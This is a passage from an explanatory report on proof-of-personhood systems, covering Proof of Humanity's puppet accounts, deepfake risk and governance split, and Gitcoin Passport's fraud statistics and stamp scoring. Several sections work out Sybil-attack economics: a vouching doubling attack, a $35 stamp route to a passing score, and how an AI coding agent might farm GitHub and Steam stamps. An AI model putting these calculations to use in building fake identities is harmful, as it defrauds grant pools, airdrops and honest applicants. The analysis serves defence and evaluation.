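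In practice, most challenges were over mistakes in the application, not fake accounts. *On PoHs ugly judicial underbelly and a way forward*, a forum post by a critic of Kleros, cites figures that Siri presented at an Ethereum conference in October 2022. As many as one in 20 applicants were challenged for an "incorrect submission", and challenges on other grounds were rare. One applicant's sheet of paper covered part of his chin. Others had a wrong letter in the address or faced the wrong way in the photo. The critic estimates that honest applicants lost about 80 ETH, Ethereum's currency, to challengers and the court. A single deposit was worth more than $150 at the time.

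Some bounty hunters used vouching to win these deposits. Nobody can challenge an application until a member has vouched for it, so the bounty hunters would find a stranger's application with a mistake in it, vouch for the stranger, and then challenge the application. They weren't penalized for vouching, because the penalty covers only duplicates and false identities. A vouch was therefore weaker evidence that two people knew each other than the rules implied.

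### Puppets in the registry

Registrants received a steady stream of a token called UBI, as Berman explained in *Democracy Awakens* when the project set up its voting system. The tokens gave people a reason to register others and keep their keys, the practice that had overrun Idena.

Volunteers in the project's Spanish-speaking group found signs of this by tracing the tokens. In the forum thread *PoH - the human farm*, one of them reported that about 115 profiles were sending their UBI to the same person. The names were all invented, which the rules allowed. The money then passed through five addresses, each used for a single transaction, on its way to an exchange. Another member pointed out that someone helping newcomers manage their funds could leave a similar trail. The use of single-transaction addresses makes that explanation less likely, but it doesn't prove who held the keys.

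Another thread, *[Phase-1] HIP 33*, describes the removal of "120 or so puppet profiles", which may be the same ones. All of them had got through the challenge period. An earlier operator, known as Cryptoevangelist, had been less careful. Challengers stopped many of Cryptoevangelist's profiles during registration, often using incriminating evidence the operator had volunteered.

The 120 profiles exposed a gap in the incentives. A challenger who stops an application wins a deposit, but that deposit has been returned by the time someone is registered, so there is no reward for getting a registered profile removed. Requesting a removal cost roughly $40 in transaction fees, or about $4,800 for 120 profiles. The thread's main contributor believed that Kleros had covered the cost. A simple bounty for removals wouldn't work, because a puppeteer could register puppets, report them, and collect the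 bounty. The contributor instead proposed electing a handful of prosecutors, who would each lose a deposit if caught cheating.

Jurors also had no explicit rule against puppets. In July 2022 greenlucid (2022), in *[Phase 2] HIP-55* proposed one, because people had been getting in by farming and by registering relatives and keeping the relatives' keys. greenlucid accepted that nobody can prove who holds a private key, and asked jurors to act when puppetry was a very likely explanation. The critic of Kleros thought this would punish poor people for joining in groups. A person who pays the fees for a whole family looks much like a puppeteer, and a careful puppeteer would hide the payments. Idena had faced the same problem with its pools.

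The proposal passed its September 2022 vote by 257 to 176, but failed at a later stage. The margin was 81 votes in a registry of nearly 20,000 people. A farm of 120 profiles, less than 1% of the registry, could have reversed the result by voting together.

Ohlhaver and colleagues write that Proof of Humanity, like the iris-scanning project Worldcoin, was "riddled with exploits". For Proof of Humanity, they cite only "Sock Puppeteer", a document used as evidence in a dispute over one profile. It supports an accusation against that account but is weak evidence about the other 19,000. The forum threads are better evidence, but they support the milder claim that puppeteers got well over 100 accounts into the registry and the project had no reliable way to pay for their removal. One contributor to the HIP 33 thread used 200 puppets among 10,000 profiles, or 2%, as a working assumption. In Idena,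 by comparison, a few operators controlled about 40% of accounts. Proof of Humanity's true share could be higher than 2%, since a carefully run puppet looks like any other member.

### Could a generated video get in?

There seems to be no documented case of Proof of Humanity accepting or catching an AI-generated video. The critic wrote in late 2022 that it hadn't happened yet. *Using graph analysis to prevent Sybil attacks*, a proposal still under discussion on the project's forum in November 2026, says vouching and challenges have kept the registry from being overrun, and treats generated videos as a future danger. Kleros's FAQ includes a deepfake accusation only as an example of how to request a removal.

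This is weak evidence that the check works, because a successful fake would leave no record. The check was also designed to counter the video generators of 2021. Current ones can produce a short clip of an invented person saying a given sentence, and ordinary editing software can add the account address. An invented face also helps the faker because it matches nobody else in the registry.

Jurors would have few clues that a video was fake. In 2025 a California judge, Victoria Kolakowski, recognised two videos in a lawsuit as fake, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. The speaker was monotone, didn't pause where a person would, and chose odd words. But people reading a set sentence into a phone are often monotone too, and they don't choose their words. Kleros concedes that if deepfakes become undetectable, the registry will have to ask for other evidence.

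Until then, the main obstacle to a generated person is that a member must vouch for them, and one dishonest member is enough. A member can vouch for only one pending application at a time, but each fake that gets in can vouch for another. If every application passes, the number of accounts doubles every three and a half days, so one account becomes 1,024 after ten rounds, or five weeks. At $150 each, the 512 deposits in the last round would tie up $76,800, which the attacker would get back. A challenger who exposed one fake would also remove the account that vouched for it, but not the rest.

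*The way forward for Proof Of Humanity (Origin)*, a forum post from July 2023, suggested that suspicious applicants talk to challengers on a live video call. It also suggested that everyone state in their video that they control the account, so that anyone hired to register an account for someone else would have to lie in public. The post also recommended graph analysis and a partnership with BrightID, although Proof of Humanity's website lists graph analysis as "vulnerable to advances in AI".

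The later proposal works out the graph analysis in more detail, sorting members into green, gray and red by how well connected they are. One vouch from a green or gray member would still be enough, but each vouch from a red member would double the number required, and at least half would have to come from green or gray members. An applicant with three red vouches would need eight in total, with the other five from green or gray members.

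This would slow down the doubling attack if the system marks the fakes red quickly enough. But newcomers would start with their voucher's colour, so a well-connected member who turns dishonest would produce green fakes, which could vouch for others until the system marked them red. The proposal would also do nothing about puppets with real friends in the registry.

### The token, the split and the second version

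The registry grew quickly at first. *On the Proof of Humanity project* (Jaza, 2022) put it at about 15,000 people in April 2022, and *Universal Basic Income for Humanity* (Siri, 2022) mentioned almost 20,000 receiving UBI that October. Kleros's own figure for the first version is almost 19,000. That is more than Idena had at its peak, but these are totals of people who registered, and each registration lasted only a year.

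Growth was expensive because registrants needed a deposit, which other people could contribute to, and paid Ethereum's transaction fees. It also depended heavily on the UBI token. The July 2023 forum post on the way forward described the token as "extremely useful" in attracting people but said its founder seemed to have abandoned it. The post's writer was on Kleros's side of a bitter split with the token's supporters, so this isn't a neutral account.

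The split was about who controlled the registry. Its members had one vote each, but holders of Kleros's token served as the jurors who decided who could be a member. In October 2022 a seat on the jury required 8,700 PNK, worth about $260. The critic argued that Kleros earned fees from disputes and so had no reason to make registration easier. Kleros's supporters wanted stronger powers against puppets. In November 2022 the members decided to divide the project. Under the plan, *[Phase 3][Binding] HIP-74*, Kleros would run one registry and the UBI supporters another, both starting from the existing list of members.

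For *Proof of Humanity* (2024), Cossar, Merk and colleagues interviewed members and studied their discussions. They blame the split on weak democratic institutions, which left the community without a good way to reconcile its factions. Verifying that each voter was a different person had not solved this problem. Some members soon wanted to undo the split, and in July 2023 a proposal to cancel it won 91% in a first-round vote.

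Kleros has since launched the second version of Proof of Humanity, which runs on both Ethereum and the cheaper Gnosis Chain. Each person now has a permanent ID that they keep even if they lose their private key. Valid profiles carried over, but people whose registration had expired had to register again, according to Kleros' *Proof of Humanity 2.0 launch FAQ*.

The project is still active. Its developers were adding email notifications in May 2026, and members were asking for help with renewals on the forum that November. It has also gone back to paying people to register. In January, Kleros (2026) offered 1,200 PNK to each of the first 10,000 people to claim it, and twice as much to those who stake the tokens in the court that judges new applicants. At the October 2022 price, 1,200 PNK would be worth about $36. Lower fees make registration cheaper for honest applicants, but also for a puppeteer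 who registers hired people and collects the payment.

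## Gitcoin Passport, now Human Passport: a score built from many weak signals

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other shared resources, accepted BrightID, Idena and Proof of Humanity accounts as evidence that its donors were real, but didn't rely on any one of them. It also counted phone numbers and old accounts on the coding site GitHub. This approach grew into Gitcoin Passport, which gives people a score based on the evidence they collect.

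Gitcoin needed a defence against fake accounts because it distributes grants by quadratic funding, in which the number of donors matters more than the amount they give. Gitcoin adds up the square roots of a project's donations, squares the total and subtracts the donations to get the matching grant. A project that receives one $100 donation is due (√100)² − 100 = $0. If the donor splits the $100 equally among 100 accounts, the project is due (100 × √1)² − 100 = $9,900. Gitcoin then scales these amounts to fit a fixed pool of matching money, so a cheat's gains come out of other projects' shares.

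Changing the matching formula can't completely remove the temptation to split a donation across several accounts. In *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*, Joel_m and umarkhaneth imagine a formula that never rewards splitting. Because Alice and Bob could be one person with two accounts, it can't pay more for their two donations than for a single donation of the combined amount. The same applies to every donor added, so the formula has to count the whole crowd as one donor. A single donor attracts no matching money, so the formula would never pay any.

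Transaction fees used to discourage people from splitting a donation across multiple accounts. Gitcoin began accepting donations over a cheaper network in its seventh round, and it concluded that it would have to raise "the price of identity" instead, according to Gitcoin's *A Community Based Roadmap for Sybil Detection Across Web 3* (2022).

### Trust bonuses and Sybil hunters

Gitcoin's *How do you prevent Sybil attacks?* lists GitHub accounts, text-message codes, BrightID and Idena among the early checks. Donors who verified more of these earned a bigger "trust bonus". Those who had verified nothing could direct half the usual matching money, and those with the full bonus could direct one and a half times the usual amount. This reduced the reward for fake accounts but didn't remove it. In the example above, 100 unverified accounts would still attract $4,950 before scaling.

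Gitcoin therefore also searched for fakes among the donors. By its thirteenth round, GR13, a human reviewer's confident verdict determined whether an account was treated as fake. If no reviewer had looked at the account, Gitcoin applied fixed rules, and if no rule covered it, Gitcoin used a machine-learning model, according to its *GR13 Governance Brief*. Donations from flagged accounts still reached the projects, but Gitcoin no longer matched them.

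The table combines the flags in Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report* with estimates of the true number of fakes, mostly from Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief*. The estimates are based on human reviewers' judgments of sampled accounts.

| Round | Donors flagged | Share of donors flagged | Share of donations flagged | Value of flagged donations | Estimated share of fake donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR11 (September 2021) | 853 | 5.1% | 6.6% | Not given | 6.4% |
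| GR12 (December 2021) | 8,100 | 29.7% | 23.8% | $710,000 | 16.4% or 26.3% |
| GR13 (March 2022) | 2,071 | 12.4% | 7.8% | $68,000 | 14.1% |
| GR14 (June 2022) | 16,073 | 35.9% | 28.0% | $337,000 | 22.1% |
| GR15 (September 2022) | 9,176 | 23.1% | 33.5% | $225,000 | Not given |

In GR13 Gitcoin flagged fewer accounts than the estimated 2,453 fakes, so it probably missed at least 380. In GR14 it flagged 16,073 accounts, when the estimate was 9,916. If that estimate is right, more than 6,000 real donors lost their influence over the matching money. Only 641 of the flags came from human reviewers. Gitcoin had cut human reviews from 12,000 to 3,000, which saved $10,000 to $15,000 but made the model rely too heavily on the fixed rules.

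The estimates are also uncertain because nobody had a list of confirmed fakes to check them against. *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (Lessa Bernardineli, 2021) gives two estimates for GR12, depending on whether the count includes accounts that Gitcoin had disqualified separately. The dollar figures are uncertain too, and for GR14, Gitcoin had earlier reported $879,000.

Many of the flagged donors were after airdrops, the free tokens that crypto projects sometimes give early supporters, rather than the matching money. They donated small sums from many accounts in the hope of receiving several shares. During GR13, reviewers found a video encouraging this. Gitcoin allowed people to chase airdrops from one account but not from several, because the extra accounts distorted the matching regardless of the owner's motive. Some project owners also cheated. In GR15, investigators found a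 ring of 33 grants linked to about $250,000 in matching.

### Stamps and scores

Gitcoin launched Passport during GR14, and nearly 15,000 people set one up. A passport belongs to a blockchain account. The account's owner connects other accounts or documents, and each one that qualifies earns a stamp, a piece of evidence worth a certain number of points. Gitcoin (2023) set the points by comparing the stamps that known humans and known fakes tended to hold. Each organisation that uses Passport chooses its own pass mark, usually 20. Stamps expire after 90 days, and the owner then has to verify them again.

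The system converts a GitHub account's identifier into a code that is always the same for that account. Once one passport has claimed the code, no other passport gets points for it, which stops one account from supporting many passports. Human Passport's *Proof of Personhood Explained* (2026) describes a network of computers that jointly performs this kind of calculation, so that no single operator can reconstruct the underlying data.

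This doesn't stop a person with two GitHub accounts from using each one for a separate passport. A score of 20 shows only that whoever holds the private key had access to enough accounts, documents or transaction history to earn 20 points. Gitcoin acknowledged in 2023 that this threshold couldn't keep out every fake.

Some stamps are worth far more than others. According to Human Passport's *Passport Stamp Weights*, an account's history on Ethereum can earn 22.5 points, and its history of trading NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, can earn 22.1. Either is enough to pass. A government ID earns 16 points, a face scan 6, and a Google account about half a point.

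### The price of a fake

Passport is meant to make a fake account cost more than it can earn. Gitcoin's *Building Sybil Resistance using Cost of Forgery* says that "any anti-Sybil scheme can be cracked at some cost" and advises projects to keep each person's reward below that cost. This is a weaker goal than uniqueness, because it is met even if one person holds a hundred passports, as long as that person loses money by doing so.

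Nobody seems to know what a fake Human Passport costs. *The Price of Forgery* (Porobov, 2026) says that no proof-of-personhood method has a public price for forgery. It proposes finding that price by paying people to declare their own accounts fake, and raising the offer until large numbers accept.

The following example takes its requirements and points from Human Passport's *Credential Map and Weights*, but the costs are assumptions. The staking cost is small because the owner eventually gets the tokens back.

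| Stamp | What it takes | Points | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Code contributions on 120 days | 6.026 | $10 |
| Identity staking | Locking up Gitcoin's token, GTC, at the highest of three levels | 5.663 | $3 |
| Discord | A year-old account in at least 10 chat groups, with two linked accounts | 2.800 | $5 |
| Steam | 100 hours of video games and 10 achievements | 2.800 | $10 |
| LinkedIn | An account | 1.531 | $4 |
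| Phone | A working number | 1.521 | $3 |
| Total | | 20.341 | $35 |

If a fake passport costs $35 and an airdrop pays $20 per person, an attacker loses $15 on each fake. But the same passport can claim from other airdrops before its stamps expire. With three $20 airdrops, the attacker would make $25 per passport, or $25,000 from 1,000 passports, even though each project had followed Gitcoin's advice.

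Porobov adds that the price depends on how many fakes an attacker can use. The attacker's profit is *n*(*R* − *c*) − *F*, where *n* is the number of fakes, *R* the reward for each, *c* the cost of each, and *F* the setup cost. Suppose someone spends $20,000 on software that makes fakes for $10 each. With a $20 reward, the attack loses money below 2,000 accounts and makes money above that. A program may therefore become unsafe as it grows, even if the reward stays the same.

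Hiring a real person could be cheaper than faking one. If an operator pays someone $10 to scan their passport and face, plus perhaps $5 in fees, the account costs $15 and passes with 22 points. This is the puppeteering that overran Idena, and better detection of fake documents wouldn't stop it. Gitcoin acknowledges that the cost of bribing people also has to exceed the reward. It adds that someone promoting a project or an agenda may accept losing money on fakes.

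### Passport's record in Gitcoin's own rounds

Gitcoin first required Passport in January 2023. About 10% of the passports that donors submitted failed, and another 10% of donors had none, according to Gitcoin's *Ratify the Results of January’s Alpha Rounds*. Technical faults had stopped some people from verifying, so Gitcoin gave donors two more weeks. Gitcoin thought Passport worked well against simple networks of fake accounts, but more sophisticated attacks got through, which staff had to remove by hand.

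The same thing happened that spring, when Gitcoin lowered the pass mark to 15. It revised the results twice as volunteers and staff found more suspicious accounts. One volunteer objected that Gitcoin hadn't published its methods for excluding donors, and Gitcoin replied that publishing everything would help attackers.

Stamps made little difference to where the money went. Joel_m and umarkhaneth analysed a later round, GG19, and found that using stamps moved only 9,643 DAI (a coin worth about a dollar) compared with using no Passport. A new model that judges accounts by their transaction history would have moved 82,356 DAI. Cluster matching, which reduces a project's matching money if its donors give in similar patterns, moved 180,234 DAI.

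These figures don't show how many fakes each method caught. To judge whether money had shifted toward more legitimate projects, a team member rated each project's legitimacy from 1 to 5, which the two writers call a "hand-wavey approximation". Projects with low ratings lost more money under the model than under stamps. The writers also warned that attackers had had many rounds to practise against stamps and none against the model. Stamps may have deterred some cheats from donating, and an analysis of donations can't count them.

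Starting with GG20 in spring 2024, Gitcoin relied on the model and cluster matching, and donors no longer needed stamps. The model excluded 42.4% of wallets, which had given 22.6% of the money, according to Gitcoin's *GG20 Program Round Matching Results*. Gitcoin admitted that the model sometimes mistook new users for fakes. In a later round with 333 donors, 33% received full matching, 6.3% received partial matching and the other 61% received none, according to Gitcoin's *GG22 Allo Builders Advancement Round Retrospective*. Unlike the reports from 2021 and 2022, neither report compares the exclusions with an estimate of the true number of fakes, so it is impossible to tell how many of the excluded donors were real.

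Gitcoin's *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) counts 9,991 donors but doesn't give the share that the model excluded. A forum user alleged that some projects had sent money to addresses with passports and that those addresses had then donated it back. Gitcoin said it was investigating. By then Passport had a new owner and was competing for grants. Human Passport (2025) openly described itself as "both a defender and a grantee". Its model helped decide which donors counted, and it received $20,000, as much as any project in its category.

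### What software can earn, and what needs a face

The route to 20 points in the table above requires no identity document or face scan, and software could arguably complete it without a human. An AI coding agent can contribute to GitHub on 120 different days. Software can also keep a game running for 100 hours, although Steam players must earn achievements and divide their time among several games. Human Passport's *Stamp re-weight* (2026) nevertheless calls gaming history "hard to fabricate at scale". The sites that host these accounts may detect and close automated ones, and the agent would need money for the stake and a phone number. There seems to be no published test of how many stamps a current agent can collect unaided.

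An agent could also buy, sell and transfer tokens for months to build up a transaction history. Whether this would earn enough points depends on the model's criteria, which the company keeps secret, as Human Passport's *Stamp Re-weight* (2024) explains.

Agents can't get a government ID or a live face of their own, so the stamps that resist them best are mostly the ones that make Passport more biometric. The ID stamp can use the chip in a biometric passport, and the face scan is itself biometric. Another stamp combines an ID check with a search of sanctions lists. The Binance stamp, worth 10 points, relies on the cryptocurrency exchange's own identity checks. Passport uses cryptography to avoid revealing the documents, but users still need to have them.

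People with a long history on Ethereum can avoid all of this, but newcomers mostly can't. Human Passport's *Scoring 20, for Humans* lists the best stamps for beginners. Someone who collected all of them except the ID, face, sanctions and staking stamps would have 19.2 points, just short of passing. Someone who doesn't write code would have only 13.2, or 18.8 after staking the maximum on themselves. To pass, they would need other members to join in the staking, or they would have to show a document or their face. The passport scan is free for a proof that lasts a week and costs $3 for a reusable one, so the main obstacle is lacking the right papers.

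### Are many signals better than one?

Human Passport argues that every method has a weakness, but that an attacker would have to defeat several at once to beat a combination. Suppose a fake account has a 10% chance of passing each of three checks. If the checks are independent, its chance of passing all three is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. But if the same purchase that passes one check also passes the other two, the chance is still one in ten.

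Passport's checks often aren't independent. Someone who buys the private key to an old Ethereum account gets its transaction history, its NFTs and any Binance token attached to it, which together are worth up to 54.6 points. Passport also adds up points instead of requiring a user to pass every check, so an attacker can choose the cheapest 20 points. Human Passport says a single valuable stamp can be enough, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that an attacker must defeat several.

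One clear advantage of combining signals is that the operator can replace those that fail. Passport dropped a stamp from the analytics company Trusta in December 2024 and one from the exchange Coinbase in February 2025, both because of rising fraud. It dropped BrightID in its January 2026 update, citing the effort of maintaining the stamp and a "lack of quality human signal". The rest of the system kept working each time. The fraud involving the Trusta and Coinbase stamps shows that attackers targeted individual stamps, but the company doesn't say how many fake accounts had used the three dropped stamps, and Gitcoin's round reports don't measure any trade in ready-made passports.

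### The sale, and two million passports

Gitcoin made Passport a separate business in 2024. In February 2025 the Holonym Foundation, which makes privacy software for identity checks, announced that it had bought Passport and renamed it Human Passport. CoinDesk's *Digital Identity Startup Holonym Acquires Gitcoin Passport* (2025) reported that Holonym paid an undisclosed amount in cash and tokens, while Biometric Update's *Holonym acquires Gitcoin Passport in proof-of-personhood expansion* put the price at $10 million.

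The new owner has made AI central to its pitch. Human Passport says that AI already defeats CAPTCHAs and basic checks for a live face, and that a combination of signals is harder to crack. It also wants to verify the person behind an AI agent that shops or votes for them. A passport could show that someone with 20 points had authorised the agent, but it couldn't show whether that person had also authorised others.

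All the figures for Passport's overall size come from the company. It reported about 450,000 users in November 2023, 2.2 million in April 2025, and 2.3 million passports in February 2026, so growth has slowed sharply. The last figure is for all passports created, including any that never reached 20 points and any extra ones held by the same person.

The amount the company says it has "protected" rose from $380 million to $512 million between April 2025 and February 2026. This figure is probably the total that its partners handed out, not the losses that Passport prevented. In February 2025, human.tech (2025), Holonym's product brand, said more modestly that Passport had helped distribute $225 million in grants and airdrops. There seem to be no good public figures on how many fakes it stopped or missed in those airdrops.
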